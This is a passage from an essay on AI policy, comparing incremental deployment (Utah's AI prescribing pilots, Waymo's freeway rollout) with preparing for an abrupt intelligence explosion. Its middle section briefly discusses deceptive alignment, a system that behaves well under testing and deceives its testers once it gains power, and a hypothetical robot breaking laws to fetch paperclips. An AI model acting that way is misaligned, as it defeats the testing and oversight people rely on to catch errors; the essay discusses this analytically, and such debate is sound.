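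The trigger has to be well below the dangerous level, and how far below depends on the speed of progress. Suppose a company tests its models every six months and needs a year to build a safeguard. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger just after a test, and the safeguard is ready 18 months later. If the measured ability doubles every seven months, it grows about sixfold in that time, so the trigger can be no higher than a sixth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles five times, and the trigger can be no higher than one thirty-second. At this faster rate, building the safeguard in advance cuts the delay to six months and raises the limit to almost a third.

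### Prescriptions in Utah and cars on freeways

In October 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks only a sample. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the second-stage reviews are daily, the sample checks are weekly, and the trial ends on 5 October 2027. The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne. A physician who finds a mistake the next day can usually correct it before it does lasting harm.

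The patient numbers are small, though. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in a thousand, there would be a 90% chance of no such case among the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of none among the first 500. Even if there were no serious harm in 500 patients, that would only be good evidence that the rate was below about 0.6%. Rare errors are most likely to appear in the third stage, when the AI treats the most patients and physicians check the smallest share of its decisions. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. They may still have disagreed with nearly four in every hundred, and the figure doesn't show how serious those disagreements were or who was right.

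An earlier trial in Utah carries more risk. An AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including drugs for diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* explains that physicians review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to pause the trial while they discussed it. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because physicians were still approving every renewal. It promised that the AI would have to prove safe in each phase before the next could begin, and said it could change or cancel the trial if the AI missed its safety benchmarks.

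The letter doesn't give those benchmarks as numbers. A power to cancel protects patients only if officials are willing to use it, and bad results would be harder to explain away if officials had published the error rate that would end the trial. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". The Nolla trial may also conflict with federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can suspend its own rules but not federal ones, which may require the AI to be approved as a medical device.

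Waymo took much longer over its steps and has had to suspend one. It opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to other cities, but didn't offer the public freeway rides until November 2025. When California barred its cars from freeways a year later, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time in 2026. Fortune reported that the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo could stop the freeway rides quickly because it runs the whole fleet itself, and it could keep the city rides going because it had added freeways as a separate step.

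Utah set its stages in advance, whereas Waymo mostly chose when to expand, subject to permits. Waymo's cars had a low rate of injury crashes but still mishandled a freeway construction closure. Each new step may bring situations that earlier ones didn't include, so careful developers have to keep checking even after a long run of good results.

### Three conditions

These cases suggest three conditions for developing a technology step by step:

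1. A warning comes before serious harm.
2. People can undo their errors.
3. People can correct errors faster than the technology changes.

Acne prescriptions meet all three fairly well. Advanced AI may not.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect warnings because organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. In their example, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. The owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory. This argument is good for clumsy systems but much weaker for a system that behaves well during tests and badly once it has power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering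 problem and expect better AI to help people detect it. They may be right, but success at a series of small steps can't show this, because a system that deceives its testers will also pass every step.

People can undo only some errors. Waymo can recall its cars and a physician can change a prescription, but nobody can recall a model's published weights or a pathogen that has spread. Small steps are therefore most useful before an irreversible act, because they let people learn as much as possible while they can still stop.

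The third condition can partly be checked with arithmetic. Suppose a government takes two years to notice a problem, write a rule and enforce it. In 2025, METR first estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, they would grow about 11-fold in two years. At METR's newer estimate of 3.6 months, they would grow about 100-fold. A rule written for AI that can do a day's work would take effect when AI could do about two weeks' work at the slower rate, or five months' work at the faster one. To limit the growth to 11-fold at the faster rate, the government would have to finish in about a year.

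Regulation can take longer than the two years assumed here. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, and the act entered into force in August 2024. Time horizons overstate the problem in one way, because regulators mostly have to keep up with how people use AI, which changes more slowly than what AI can do. That gives a hospital regulator more time, but it doesn't help against attackers.

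All three conditions are claims about the future. Someone who recommends small steps has to expect that warnings will come and that people will be able to act on them in time, though they don't have to forecast a date or choose a growth curve. Popper's argument counts against certainty about either expectation as much as against certainty about any other forecast.

### Preparing before the evidence arrives

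The strongest case against relying on small steps is that a break could make all three conditions fail together. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would have happened if the technical and social changes from 1925 to 2025 had taken ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would still have thought, argued and learned at their normal speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to cause an acceleration of about this size, and that learning by trial and error would then be too slow.

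They add that some opportunities disappear before the evidence arrives. For example, the United States and China could agree now that whichever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it has no reason to make the deal. Countries cannot reach such an agreement by trial and error, because they get only one attempt.

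MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, but they argue for preparing without waiting for certainty. They compare waiting to buying home insurance after smoke starts coming under the kitchen door. Much of the preparation they recommend requires few resources, so little is lost if no explosion happens.

The comparison with insurance supports cheap precautions better than expensive ones. Insurers know roughly how many houses burn down each year, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and that experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. If a precaution would prevent damage worth a hundred times its cost, it is worth buying when the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, so estimates that range from 0.1% to 10% don't settle whether to buy it. If it would prevent damage worth ten thousand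 times its cost, it is worth buying even at the lowest of those estimates.

House insurance also pays out however the fire began, but preparations for one imagined break may be useless if a different one occurs. During the 1960 presidential campaign, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that it had only a handful, but by 1967 the United States had deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles. The imagined gap was one reason for building them, and it helped to justify an arms race that made both countries less safe.

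Preparation can also concentrate power. Putting all advanced AI development into a single project might remove the pressure to cut corners on safety, but whoever controlled the project would have enormous power, as MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly against nonproliferation, their term for any attempt to limit how many people have powerful AI. If safety depends on a few companies keeping their models secret, one theft can defeat it. A single flaw in a model also exposes all the products that depend on it, even if there are thousands, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

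The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear treaties work as well as they do because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent. Chips are a closer equivalent than the paper allows, but controls on chips limit who can train the next leading model much more than who can run one that is already public. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that public models are at most a few months behind the best, so restrictions would provide only months to build other defences. They also concede that governments have done little to build those defences. A country that rejects restrictions in favour of resilience but doesn't fund it will have neither. Resilience requires laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

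### Choices that are sound in either case

The table compares relying on small steps with preparing for one abrupt break, and adds a third policy that combines parts of both.

| Policy | If change is gradual | If change is abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for evidence, then correct in small steps | Most mistakes stay small, and people learn from them | Some corrections come too late |
| Prepare for one break by restricting AI to a few developers | Less competition, and a few people gain great power for little benefit | More time to react if the restrictions hold, and little protection if they fail |
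| Take small steps, and build defences that help in either case | Some money spent earlier than necessary | Some defences ready, though perhaps too weak |

The third policy is the only one without a clearly bad result in either column, although it could still fail in a very fast break. Much of it is ordinary work. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, which helps against terrorists whether or not they use AI. Security experts can look for weaknesses in hospitals and power grids before attackers do. Governments can require accident reports, protect whistleblowers and hire people who understand the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want officials to have secure access to the best models, because a government that can't use AI will struggle to keep up with companies that can.

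The two camps agree about more than their forecasts suggest. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and chip supply spread across democratic countries, and want many people to have access to leading AI. They share Narayanan and Kapoor's fear of concentrated power, although they expect a very different future. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, assumes that AI might cause a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and argues that governments should keep their options open. Someone who thinks such a transition unlikely could still accept most of these options, since a power to demand information does little harm if it is never used.

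A shared trigger would be useful for the same reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance that an intelligence explosion has begun once AI has automated, say, half the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise each advance may look too modest to justify a response. A gradualist who expects that point to be decades away gives up almost nothing by agreeing now. The two sides would still have to agree on how to measure how much of the work AI has automated.

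Not all of MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestions are sound in both cases. They say that faster progress in algorithms now could make a later explosion gentler, because it would leave less room for sudden improvement once AI takes over the research. This might help if an explosion is coming anyway. If it isn't, or if defences need the extra years, speeding up research could create the danger it was meant to reduce.

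Publishing the weights of the most capable models is the hardest case, because it helps defenders if change is gradual but can't be undone if change turns out to be abrupt. A developer who waits six months can still publish the weights. The delay hurts researchers and small companies, but the developer can reduce the harm by giving hospitals, software maintainers and other defenders supervised access in the meantime.
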